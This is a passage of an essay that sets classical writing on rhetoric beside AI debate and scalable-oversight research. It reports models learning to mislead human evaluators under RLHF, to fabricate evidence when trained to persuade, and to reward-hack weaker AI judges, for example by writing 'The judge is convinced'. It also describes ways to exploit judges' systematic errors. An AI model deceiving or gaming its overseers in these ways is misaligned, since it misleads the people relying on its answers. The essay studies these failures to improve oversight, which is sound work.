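Plato also claimed that a speaker who is rewarded for pleasing a crowd comes to resemble it. The debaters that Elasky and colleagues tested could not change in this way because they did not learn from the verdicts. To test Plato's claim, researchers have to train a speaker on a judge's verdicts.

### One speaker and a judge who cannot check

The simplest test of Plato's claim has a single speaker and no opponent. A developer who wants correct answers rewards a model for winning approval, and gets a model that is better at winning approval for wrong ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call this effect "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended"), a name taken from the Greek dispute.

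Researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program. They approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the training, although the work was hardly more accurate. One version of the training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41% to 65%, counting only story questions that the model got wrong both before and after it.

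These figures need a large caveat. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the model was given only the opening of each story during training. In nearly nine cases out of ten, that was too little to answer the question. The reward model that scored its answers was not given the story at all. When they gave both models the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the judge exploitation disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the exploitation did not return. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people. They accept the general point that rewarding approval can teach a model to mislead.

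Because of the flaw, the model was like Gorgias before the assembly, where neither the speaker nor the judge knows the subject. A speaker in that position can improve only by becoming more convincing. Once the model could find the right answer and the reward model had some way to check it, giving the right answer became a good way to earn the reward.

### More claims, and more false ones

In a political conversation, listeners can check little of what they hear. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They measured how far people's opinions moved on a 100-point scale, compared with those of people who had no such conversation. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims, using an AI system whose ratings agreed well with those of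 professional fact-checkers.

In one test, researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With openly available models, this made the conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Both effects are small, and OpenAI's ordinary training made a bigger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

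The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a system would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average set-up. It would also make more checkable claims per conversation (about 22, against an average of under six), and a larger share of them would be inaccurate (29.7%, against an average of 16.0%).

The number of claims seems to explain most of this. People changed their views most when a model gave them many facts, or what sounded like facts, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. The falsehoods do not seem to have helped. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive.

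These listeners wanted evidence, unlike the children who judge Plato's doctor, but they could not easily tell good evidence from bad. Speakers who gave them what they wanted became less accurate, even though the speakers gained nothing from the inaccuracy itself.

### A prosecutor with no defence to answer

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to persuade, whereas picking the most persuasive of a dozen replies leaves the model unchanged. The training used records of 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. The model played the prosecutor, with no one arguing for the defence, and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror, played by a larger model, to convict. Its reward depended almost entirely on how much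 the juror's stated belief in conviction rose.

Before training, two prosecutor models of different sizes raised a sceptical juror's belief by 37 and 49 percentage points. After training, both raised it by 86. They also went from inventing about one piece of evidence per case to more than six. The fabrication carried over to two tasks they had not been trained on, persuading a buyer to view a house and advising a patient on nutrition.

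The tactics associated with the largest changes in the juror's belief included fabrication and misrepresentation, but also ordinary logical argument. The prosecutor's reward depended only on how much the juror's belief changed, so training could favour whichever tactics were easiest to find.

Wei and colleagues then tested whether the prosecutors recognised their own fabrications. They collected fabricated claims and asked versions of each model from before, during and after training whether the claims were true. Later versions accepted more of the same claims, and all versions did worse when asked in the middle of arguing a case. This is the closest these experiments come to Socrates' warning that Callicles would have to become like the people he courted, since the speaker seems to have started believing what it told the juror. But every claim in the test was false, so a model that had only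 become more likely to answer "true" to any claim would have produced the same result.

With extra training, the prosecutors learned to identify fabrications almost perfectly, but they went on using about as many improper tactics as before. Explaining in the instructions which tactics were improper helped at first, but the benefit faded as training continued. Penalties worked better. Another model read each speech, and the prosecutor lost reward for every improper tactic that model found. Combined with the instructions, the penalties cut the use of improper tactics by more than half, though the prosecutors then gained less in persuasiveness. They did best on both honesty and persuasiveness when they had first studied a stronger model's speeches that were free of improper tactics.

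A defence lawyer with the same list of evidence could impose a similar penalty by pointing out each invention to the juror, but only if the juror then held it against the prosecutor.

### Rivals who never answer each other

A rival offers much less protection if he makes a separate pitch instead of answering the first speaker's claims. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters compared two messages at a time, neither of which answered the other, and each model learned from the message that most of the audience preferred.

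Misleading or otherwise harmful content became more common in about nine out of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some of the increases are smaller than they sound. The largest, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, was from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, and disinformation fell for the other model. In one of the sales tests, misrepresentation rose by more than half but the model won almost no additional customers, so some of the dishonesty brought no visible benefit, as in the political conversations.

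### When the other side can reply

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had two copies of a small model debate questions about stories, and each copy could read and rebut the other's arguments. The judge could see only the passages that the debaters quoted. Training the debaters to win made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a single consultant to persuade the same judge did not produce a similar improvement.

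It is less clear how much of this came from rebuttal. The researchers also had two consultants argue for different answers without seeing each other's arguments, then showed the judge both cases. This closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate, so a large part of the benefit came from having both cases to compare. But the judge's accuracy increased as debaters became more skilled, which did not happen with consultants.

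In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a way to predict the effects of training using less compute. A model wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, and a weaker model judged them. The group then calculated how accurate the solver would be if it submitted whichever of several solutions the judge liked best. On programming problems, choosing from more solutions won the judge's approval more often but produced fewer correct programs. Adding a critic removed this effect. On a set of visual puzzles, choosing the judge's favorite raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, so approval is sometimes a good guide to correctness.

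Letting the solver reply helped further on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs. Picking the most damaging criticisms instead of typical ones made no measurable difference. If that held in real training, a developer could use an ordinary critic and train only the solver. But the main results cover just 28 problems, and choosing among existing solutions, unlike training, cannot teach a model a new trick that works on every problem.

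### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) carried out full training at Google DeepMind using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Their solver worked on competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether its final answers were right. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, which stayed the same throughout training.

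In the debate version, a critic commented on each solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the critic's reward was the remaining share, apart from penalties for breaking rules on format and length. A single model played both parts and learned from both. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that trained the solver directly on the key.

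| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge who also reads a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate that debate almost certainly has the higher peak, but they admit that this overstates the certainty because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

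They consider the behaviour after the peak more important than the two extra points. Without an answer key, a developer sees only the judge's approval, which keeps rising as the answers get worse, so the developer can't tell when to stop.

Without a critic, the solver developed tricks that had nothing to do with mathematics. Less than a third of the way through training, one trick appeared in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Nobody was training the judge, so the solutions it was reading must have caused the change. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver did not develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty.

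Gorgias boasted that he needed only one art, which may help to explain why judges are so easy to exploit. A solver trained on the judge's verdicts earned almost as much reward on new problems as on those it had practised, but the gap was much larger for a solver trained on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that each problem needs its own mathematics, while a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, so a trick that works on the judge in one problem can be reused on others.

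Reward could also improve the solver. In another test, the researchers told it to give wrong answers, which at first made it much less accurate. Training gradually undid the instruction's effect, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as before, with or without a critic.

Rivalry alone did not protect the judge here either. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions without a critic than when it read one solution at a time. In preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn worked no better than no critic. This seems to contradict Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic is enough. But a solver in training may eventually learn to get past a critic that never changes, which it cannot do when researchers only choose among its existing solutions.

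### The critic exploits the judge too

The critic also earns its reward from the judge, so it has the same reason to look for the judge's weaknesses. In preliminary runs with no length limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy then collapsed. We would expect this, because a solver that loses whatever it writes gains nothing by being right.

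The researchers dealt with this by limiting each criticism to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising the critic for going over. Training was stable with all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But they dislike the restriction, because 150 words may be too few for a critic to explain a subtle error that the judge needs to understand.

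Even with the limits, the critic became less fair. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled over the wording of problems and tried to win by emphasis.

A critic can behave badly and still be useful. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment of similar design in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The verdicts deteriorated as this exploitation grew worse, yet the solver became more accurate, perhaps because a correct solution remains somewhat harder to attack than a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues note that the experiment's problems were easier and that its solver could already answer most of them before training.

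The balance also depends on the judge. When the researchers made the judge answer without reasoning first and in fewer than 50 words, the critic relied mostly on bluffing, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply raised its accuracy nearly to the level it had reached with the normal judge and no reply. The solver's replies were loud and accusatory, but the judge went back to looking at the mathematics. With the normal judge, a reply had made no difference.

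### What an opponent changes

Plato's claim holds up well for a speaker who faces an ill-informed judge alone. The prosecutor and the unopposed solver both learned to say whatever their judges would accept, and the prosecutor may even have become worse at tracking the facts. The claim is too sweeping if it means that seeking approval always corrupts, since the story-answering model learned to answer correctly once it had the whole story and its judge could check its answers.

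A trick that fools the judge is much less useful to the solver if a critic is about to attack the solution, so the solver has more reason to get the mathematics right. Nobody rebuts the critic, at least when it speaks last, and the critic rather than the solver comes to resemble Plato's flatterer.

Unlike Athens, which had to live with both kinds of speaker, a developer can discard one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton would use the full debate only in training and keep just the solver's first answer afterwards. They compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" and do not mind if it lies, as long as the solver ends up correct and well behaved.

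Because one model plays both parts, a developer who throws away the critic's speeches still keeps a model that has practised making them. The solutions in this experiment showed little sign of the critic's habits, but Kenton and colleagues measured performance on mathematics and left wider questions about deception for later work. Since the Old Bailey prosecutors kept making things up when they moved to house sales and nutrition advice, a developer would need to check how the trained model behaves elsewhere. Training a separate critic would avoid the problem but take twice the memory.

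A critic that wins by bringing the judge to the truth would be better still. Kenton and colleagues tried to train one using an answer key. The critic learned to assess solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded only for saying whether they were right, but it improved slowly when it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too erratic to learn from or too hard to change by argument. Plato's doctor, who also knew the right answer, had much the same difficulty with the children. Even if such training worked, it would require an answer key, and a developer who had one could train the solver on it directly.

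## Rules of exchange in Athens and in AI debate

In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a word limit determined whether the critic was useful or accuracy collapsed. A debate's outcome can therefore depend on its rules as well as on the speakers and the judge. Athenian courts had rules about time, relevance and voting, and Plato and Aristotle both wrote about how two people should conduct an argument. Many of these rules have counterparts in AI debate, but researchers have tested only some of those counterparts.

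### The water-clock

*The Athenian Constitution*, by Aristotle or one of his students, describes the courts of the late fourth century BC. Water running out of a jar timed each litigant's speech. In a private case worth more than 5,000 drachmas, each side had ten measures of water for its first speech and three for its second, or about half an hour and ten minutes, judging by a clock that archaeologists found in Athens. An attendant stopped the water while the clerk read out a law or a witness's statement, so presenting evidence did not use up a litigant's time. In the most serious cases the water kept running during these readings, but both sides had the same amount.

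Plato thought the water clock harmed speakers. In the *Theaetetus* (172d–173a), Socrates compares philosophers with men who have spent their lives in court. Philosophers can change the subject when they like, and do not care how long a discussion takes if it reaches the truth. The litigant always speaks in a hurry because the clock is running, and his opponent stands over him with the written charge to keep him from straying from it. He learns to flatter the jury as a slave flatters a master, and his soul becomes small and crooked. In the *Apology*, Socrates says that he might have persuaded his own jurors if Athens, like some other cities, had given capital trials several days.

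Equal time is fair to the speakers, but it may leave a false accusation unrefuted, since one line of accusation can take a page to answer. But unlimited time is no fairer if the judge favours whoever writes more.

Another approach is to let the judge control the time, as Michael and colleagues did in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges could end the debate at any point but lost points for long debates. This works if judges know when they have heard enough, which the judge in the holiday example did not. Liu and colleagues did nearly the opposite, making judges wait a minimum time before moving on from each speech and excluding anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. The Athenian clock limited how long a speaker could talk, but it could not make the jurors pay attention.

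### Keeping to the point

Litigants in private cases swore to keep to the point. The Areopagus, a council of former officials that tried murders and deliberate woundings, banned irrelevant speech, and Aristotle praises it for this in the *Rhetoric*.

A defence speech by Lysias shows how a litigant could get around the ban. A man named Simon had accused the speaker of wounding him. The speaker tells the council that Simon once beat up his commanding officer on campaign and that the generals threw him out of the army. He then says he could tell them much more about Simon, but that the rules of the court forbid it.

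Some AI researchers rely on the judge to ignore irrelevant material. The instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) say that the judge will ignore speaking style and consider only the argument. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to ignore persuasive language, but it failed to. When they weakened the judge and left out the critic, the solver began writing remarks such as "The judge is convinced" in its solutions.

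Liu and colleagues instead restricted the debaters, who had to keep to the facts of the detective story and could not introduce new evidence in a rebuttal. Style still affected the verdicts, since a debater who keeps to the facts can choose which ones to emphasise and how to word them.

Under a stricter rule, someone would delete irrelevant sentences before the judge reads them. The Areopagus could not do this, since its members had already heard about Simon's army career by the time anyone could object. It would be easy in a written debate, but none of the experiments described so far tried it. Whoever deleted the sentences might struggle to tell which were irrelevant without understanding the subject.

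A rule about quotation has worked better. Athenian jurors heard laws and witness statements from the clerk, and according to a speech preserved under Demosthenes' name, the penalty for citing a law that did not exist was death. Michael and colleagues had software check that the debaters' quotations came from the story, so the judge could trust the quotations without trusting the debater. The strongest early results for debate came from experiments of this kind. But the rule only works when there is a text to quote from, and it does not stop a debater from quoting selectively.

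### Short answers and an umpire

In Plato's *Protagoras* (334c–338e), the conversation nearly ends because Socrates and Protagoras cannot agree on how long an answer should be. Protagoras has just won applause for a speech on how the same thing can be good for one creature and bad for another, as olive oil is good for human hair and bad for plants. Socrates says he has a poor memory and asks for shorter answers. Protagoras asks who should decide how short. He says that if he had always argued the way his opponents told him to, nobody in Greece would have heard of him.

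Socrates gets up to leave, and the others try to stop him. Callias, the host, thinks Protagoras should be free to speak as he likes. Alcibiades, a young admirer of Socrates, complains that some speakers draw out their answers until most of the audience has forgotten the question. He adds that Socrates will not forget it, and is only joking when he says he has a poor memory.

The sophist Hippias suggests choosing an umpire to keep Socrates and Protagoras to speeches of moderate length. Everyone likes the idea except Socrates. He says that an umpire less wise than the speakers should not supervise them, that an equally wise one would do no better than they would, and that they will not find anyone wiser than Protagoras. He proposes instead that Protagoras ask questions first and then answer Socrates' questions, with everyone present supervising together. Protagoras reluctantly agrees, but Socrates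 himself soon gives a very long speech about a poem.

Socrates' argument against an umpire is weak if the umpire only enforces a limit on the length of speeches, because nobody needs to be wiser than Protagoras to tell him that his time is up. In AI debate, a simple program can count the words. The argument is much stronger against an umpire who decides what is true. Michael and colleagues make a similar point about the courts of some countries, where a magistrate investigates the case instead of leaving it to rival lawyers. An AI magistrate would need some incentive to seek the truth, and researchers turned to debate because they lacked a reliable way to provide one.

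Critics of adversarial courts also object that one side often has a better lawyer and trials take too long. Michael and colleagues answer that the same model can argue both sides and that long debates are cheap to run. They leave open whether weighing two opposing accounts of the facts leads to the truth.

### A common task

Greek philosophers also practised argument as an exercise. One person defended a thesis, and the other tried to make him contradict it by asking yes-or-no questions. In Book VIII of *Topics*, Aristotle advises both. The questioner should draw out the most absurd consequences of the thesis, and the answerer should make it clear that they result from the thesis and not from how he defended it.

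Aristotle distinguishes such contests from teaching, in which the learner should always say what he thinks, and from joint inquiry, for which nobody had yet worked out rules. Later (VIII.11), he says that questioner and answerer share a task that neither can do well alone. Anyone who obstructs it by asking quarrelsome questions or refusing to admit the obvious is a bad partner. He makes an exception for people who only want to win, since they cannot both do so.

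AI debaters fall under that exception. They have no incentive to pursue the common task, but a developer could turn some of Aristotle's advice into rules and penalise debaters that break them.

| Aristotle's advice | A possible rule for AI debaters |
|---|---|
| Accept true examples, and oppose a generalisation with a counterexample (VIII.8) | A critic who rejects a solution must give a specific case in which it fails |
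| Try attacking your own thesis before you defend it (VIII.9) | A debater must criticise its own answer first, and may change it |
| Do not raise objections that would take longer to answer than the discussion allows (VIII.10) | The judge disregards an objection if the opponent has no room to answer it |

None of the experiments described so far tested these as rules. The first looks promising, because the critic gave the judge something to check by naming a total that a faulty program would wrongly accept. The third concerns what Aristotle calls the worst kind of objection. An obfuscated argument wins in a similar way, because it is too long for the opponent to deal with. But sound arguments can be long too, so a judge who disregarded everything that took time to answer would sometimes disregard a sound argument.

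### The rule changes of 2020

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* (2020) how people obstruct debates in practice and what rules might prevent it. In late 2019, their team at OpenAI had people debate physics questions. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

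At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. This format did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then asked a new question. Aristotle allows an answerer to say that a question is unclear, but the dishonest debater did so to stall.

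The dishonest debater could also mislead by setting the terms of the discussion. If they broke the problem down in the wrong way, their later statements could all be true and still lead to the wrong answer, while the honest debater spent the whole debate attacking their argument. The team therefore had both debaters write at the same time, and required each to make their own case as well as attack the other's.

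They also spared judges from weighing two long cases against each other. In each round, a debater supported their position with two to four short claims, in no more than 250 characters. Each debater then had another 250 characters for objections, and the opponent either conceded or challenged each one. The next round took up one of the challenged objections. The judge decided the last and narrowest disagreement, and whoever won it won the debate. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

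These rules created a new difficulty, because it is hard to be precise in 250 characters. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water than before, but it does not follow that any water spills. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the iceberg does not displace more. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

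Barnes and colleagues responded with a form of cross-examination that only works properly with AI. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before it knew which step would be attacked. If the copy says it meant only the ice, the honest debater attacks the conclusion about spilling, and if it says ice and air, the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. In theory, this lets debate settle problems in NEXP, a wider class than PSPACE, because a debater can hold the opponent to the details of an argument far too long for the judge to read.

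The team also told judges to assume that exactly one debater was completely honest. A judge could then accept anything both sides agreed on, and only had to catch one debater lying. During training the debaters might both lie, which would make the assumption false. Barnes and colleagues argue that complete honesty would still be the best strategy if it usually beat every kind of dishonesty, but they admit that the rule might not reward a debater for becoming slightly more honest. Later in 2020, in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano also had judges decide which answer was better, because whether an answer was "true" could depend on definitions. They let debaters argue about whether the claims in a round together supported the answer.

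The team thought cross-examination helped in several debates, but did not measure how much more accurate it made the judges. Debaters could still win with obfuscated arguments under the new rules.

Athens had a simpler kind of cross-examination, in which the law obliged litigants to answer each other's questions. In the *Apology*, Socrates gets his accuser Meletus to say that Socrates believes in no gods, although the written charge says that he believes in new ones. The jury still convicted Socrates, because exposing a contradiction helps only if the judge counts it against the person who made it.

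Questions from the judge seem to add little. Khan and colleagues let the judge ask for clarification after each round in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), but neither they nor Elasky and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that questions had a significant effect on accuracy. An opponent who knows the subject is probably better placed than the judge to ask difficult questions. Extra rebuttals have also made little difference, except in training with a weak judge.

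### A price for failed accusations

Some of the 2020 rules gave debaters a reason to make bad objections. Barnes and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection with a better chance than that. Their untested substitute for copying human debaters had a similar problem. Each side would have two people, one of whom would leave the room early. If a debater suspected the opponent of changing an answer to suit the argument, the opponent's absent partner would answer the same question. The challenger's partner would then have to tell the two answers apart, and would win the debate by guessing correctly. A losing debater could always issue a challenge, because even a blind guess would be right half the time.

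Athens discouraged weak accusations with a fine. In most public cases any citizen could prosecute, but a prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the votes had to pay 1,000 drachmas, more than a year's wages for a craftsman, and lost the right to bring such cases again. In the *Apology*, Socrates jokes that Meletus would have had to pay the fine if two other accusers had not helped him.

A rule like this could also work for AI critics. Kenton and colleagues rewarded their critic for each of the judge's eight votes against a solution, so the critic could expect almost nothing for conceding that the solution was correct. Quibbling might win it a vote or two, and its reward could not fall below zero. If the critic were fined for objecting and winning fewer than two of the eight votes, it would do better to concede than to raise a hopeless objection.

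None of the debate experiments described so far included such a fine, though prover–estimator debate does deduct points from a prover who wrongly challenges an estimate. The Athenian fine punished accusations that failed to persuade, even if they were true, so a similar fine in AI debate might discourage a critic from raising a real error that the judge would struggle to understand.

### Many judges

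An Athenian jury usually had 201 or 401 members in a private case and at least 501 in a public one. The jurors voted as soon as the speeches ended, with no foreman and no formal discussion. Each had two bronze ballots, one with a solid axle and one with a hollow axle, and could hide which was which by covering the ends with his fingers. The majority decided the case, and a tie went to the defendant. In the *Politics*, Aristotle says that most lawgivers took care to prevent jurors from conferring.

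He also argues that people who are unremarkable individually may judge better together than a few excellent people (III.11), just as a feast to which many contribute can be better than one that a single person pays for. Different people notice different parts of a play or a piece of music, and together they judge the whole. He doubts that this is true of every crowd.

Aristotle then considers the objection that only a doctor should judge a doctor. He answers that a group may judge at least as well as the experts, unless its members are too degraded, and that the maker of a thing is not always its best judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook. This reply to Plato applies best to things whose quality people can discover by using them. The children in Plato's example eat the food too, but they cannot tell what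 it is doing to them.

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that adding judges makes a majority vote more accurate only if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 501 is almost always right. But if each judge is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 501 is right only about 1% of the time.

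Voudouris, Witte and Akata proposed juries as a defence against judge exploitation in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the paper argues that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk because its members do not all make the same errors. Majority voting does not remove a bias that the jurors share.

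Voudouris and colleagues also consider it crucial how accurately judges decide the worst claims a debater can steer them to. A judge who is right 95% of the time may still be wrong about a particular kind of question, and when a debate narrows to one small question, a skilled dishonest debater will try to make it one of that kind. A jury helps if most of its members get that question right, but if most get it wrong, a bigger jury is even more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

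Carro and colleagues tested some of this with juries of AI models, though their debaters argued for fixed statements and could not look for the jurors' weak points. Increasing juries from three members to seven did not reliably improve their verdicts. Requiring three copies of one model to agree reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. Jurors in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time when agreement was compulsory, compared with 25% when agreement was optional. These results give some support to the lawgivers who kept jurors from conferring, as does the finding that discussion did not help human judges. Juries made up of different AI models did benefit from discussion, but the researchers did not test whether such juries would do as well by voting without it.

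The AI jury in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions, which the researchers considered a weakness. In Aristotle's view, some disagreement is a good sign because it suggests that the jurors are noticing different things. The researchers had no answer key, so they could not tell whether the majority was usually right. No experiment described so far has used a jury as large as those in Athens. Hundreds of copies of one model would be cheap but would share most of their errors, and hundreds of people would be too expensive for the many thousands of verdicts that training requires.

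*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a way for debate to work with a fallible judge. It assumes that people judge wrongly on at most a small fraction of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it, and Bob may change some of the human answers that the debate relies on. Alice then needs an argument that survives a few wrong answers, wherever they fall. Researchers would still have to measure that fraction, and a test on ordinary questions might miss the errors that a debater would look for.

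## Does it matter whether the debater believes its case?

Fines and word limits are designed for speakers who will say whatever wins. Some classical writers hoped instead for speakers who know the truth and mean well. Others thought an advocate's beliefs matter little as long as someone argues the other side and a judge decides. Developers of AI debate have a similar choice between making debaters honest and designing a contest that works whatever the debaters believe.

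### What a true speaker needs to know

In the *Gorgias*, Socrates denies that rhetoric is an art. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation), he describes what would make it one. His companion Phaedrus has heard that a speaker only needs to know what the crowd will think is just. Socrates asks him to imagine that neither of them knows what a horse is, but Socrates knows that Phaedrus thinks it is the tame animal with the longest ears (260b–d). Socrates could then compose a speech praising a donkey, call it a horse, and urge Phaedrus to ride it into battle. Phaedrus finds this ridiculous. Socrates says the result is much worse when a speaker who cannot tell good from evil persuades an equally ignorant city to do evil.

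A speaker therefore has to know both the subject and the audience (270b–272b). A doctor has to know whom to give drugs to, when, and how much, as well as which ones make people warm, cold or sick. Likewise, a speaker must learn what kinds of soul there are and which speeches persuade each kind, then recognise the kind of person in front of him and know when to keep quiet.

None of this knowledge makes a speaker honest. Socrates adds only later that a sensible man would do so much work in order to speak and act in ways that please the gods, not to please other people (273e). He doesn't explain how an audience could tell which speakers have that motive.

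### The expert is the best liar

Plato saw that the same knowledge is useful for deception. In the *Phaedrus* (261e–262c), Socrates says that it is easier to mislead people about things that differ only a little, so a speaker who moves from one thing to its opposite by small steps is less likely to be caught than one who jumps. To choose those steps well, the speaker must know how alike things really are. The debater at OpenAI used this kind of resemblance by letting "the iceberg" mean sometimes the ice and sometimes the ice with its air.

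In Plato's *Hippias Minor* (Fowler's 1926 translation, 366c–369b), Socrates argues that whoever is best able to tell the truth about a subject is also best able to lie about it. He uses the example of multiplying three by seven hundred. The sophist Hippias, who is proud of his skill at calculation, could give a wrong answer every time if he wanted to lie, while an ignorant man who wanted to lie might say 2,100 by accident. Socrates finds the same in geometry and astronomy.

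Hippias complains that Socrates is picking at details. He suggests that they each give a speech and let the audience decide who speaks better, which is close to an AI debate. Socrates prefers to keep asking questions. He ends up claiming that people who do wrong deliberately are better than those who do it by accident, though he admits he sometimes thinks the opposite.

Stefou's *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily* defends the dialogue by distinguishing what a just man can do from what he wants to do. The just man refuses to act unjustly because he does not want to. Aristotle similarly thought that the sophist and the honest dialectician have the same ability but choose to use it differently.

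If Plato is right, training that makes a debater more capable also makes it a better liar. But he says a skilled speaker can also expose the resemblances that others have disguised, so a more capable opponent should be better at catching lies. He does not say which ability grows faster. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that stronger debaters made AI judges modestly more accurate. That is mildly encouraging, but those debaters had not been trained against the judge.

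### A good man who may lie

In the first century AD, the Roman teacher Quintilian wrote in *Institutio Oratoria* (H.E. Butler's translation) that the orator must be "a good man, skilled in speaking", a definition he took from the elder Cato. He also claimed that a bad man cannot be an orator, partly because greed, envy and fear of punishment leave him no peace to study.

Quintilian's better argument is that being good helps a speaker persuade. Every speaker tries to convince the judge that his case is true and honourable, and a good man will more often have such a case. Bad men sometimes reveal their character, and people may not believe them even when they tell the truth. But Quintilian also imagines a bad man with the highest eloquence, and his only answer is to refuse to call such a man an orator, which does not help a judge who has to listen to him.

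Quintilian also allows his good man to lie. The speaker may hide the truth from a judge who would otherwise condemn someone for an act that was right. He may also get a guilty man acquitted if the defendant is likely to reform or is the only general who can save the state. Quintilian judges such lies by the speaker's purpose, and points out that people tell sick children many lies for the children's own good. He might have let Plato's doctor, who told the children the truth and expected to lose, win by lying to them.

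This makes the good speaker a poor safeguard for supervising AI. Developers use a judge because they do not yet know whether they can trust the system's own judgement. A debater that deceived the judge whenever it expected a wrong verdict would be deciding the case itself. Quintilian also says that a good man's words carry more weight even when false, so a debater's reputation for honesty would make its occasional lies more damaging.

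### Leaving the truth to the judge

In *De officiis*, his book on ethics, Cicero gives the judge and the advocate different duties (2.51). The judge must always look for the truth, but an advocate may sometimes defend what is plausible "even if it be not strictly true". Cicero says he would not dare to write this if Panaetius, the strictest of the Stoics, had not agreed. If the judge does that job well and each side has an advocate, it matters much less whether either advocate believes his case.

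Even so, Cicero limits which cases an advocate may take. He allows an advocate to defend a guilty man who is not utterly wicked, but never to bring a capital charge against someone who may be innocent. Later in the same book he says that one should never take a case against the right or in defence of the wrong (2.71), which is hard to reconcile with defending the guilty.

The critic in the DeepMind training experiment constantly breaks Cicero's rule for prosecutors, because it earns reward by attacking right solutions as well as wrong ones. No innocent person suffers when it succeeds against a right solution, but the solver loses reward even though it was right.

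### Assigned sides and chosen sides

In most debate experiments, researchers tell each debater which answer to defend. This guarantees that the judge hears a case for both answers, and it lets them count how often the true side wins. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues assign consultants right answers in some cases and wrong answers in others, to imitate a worst case in which people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

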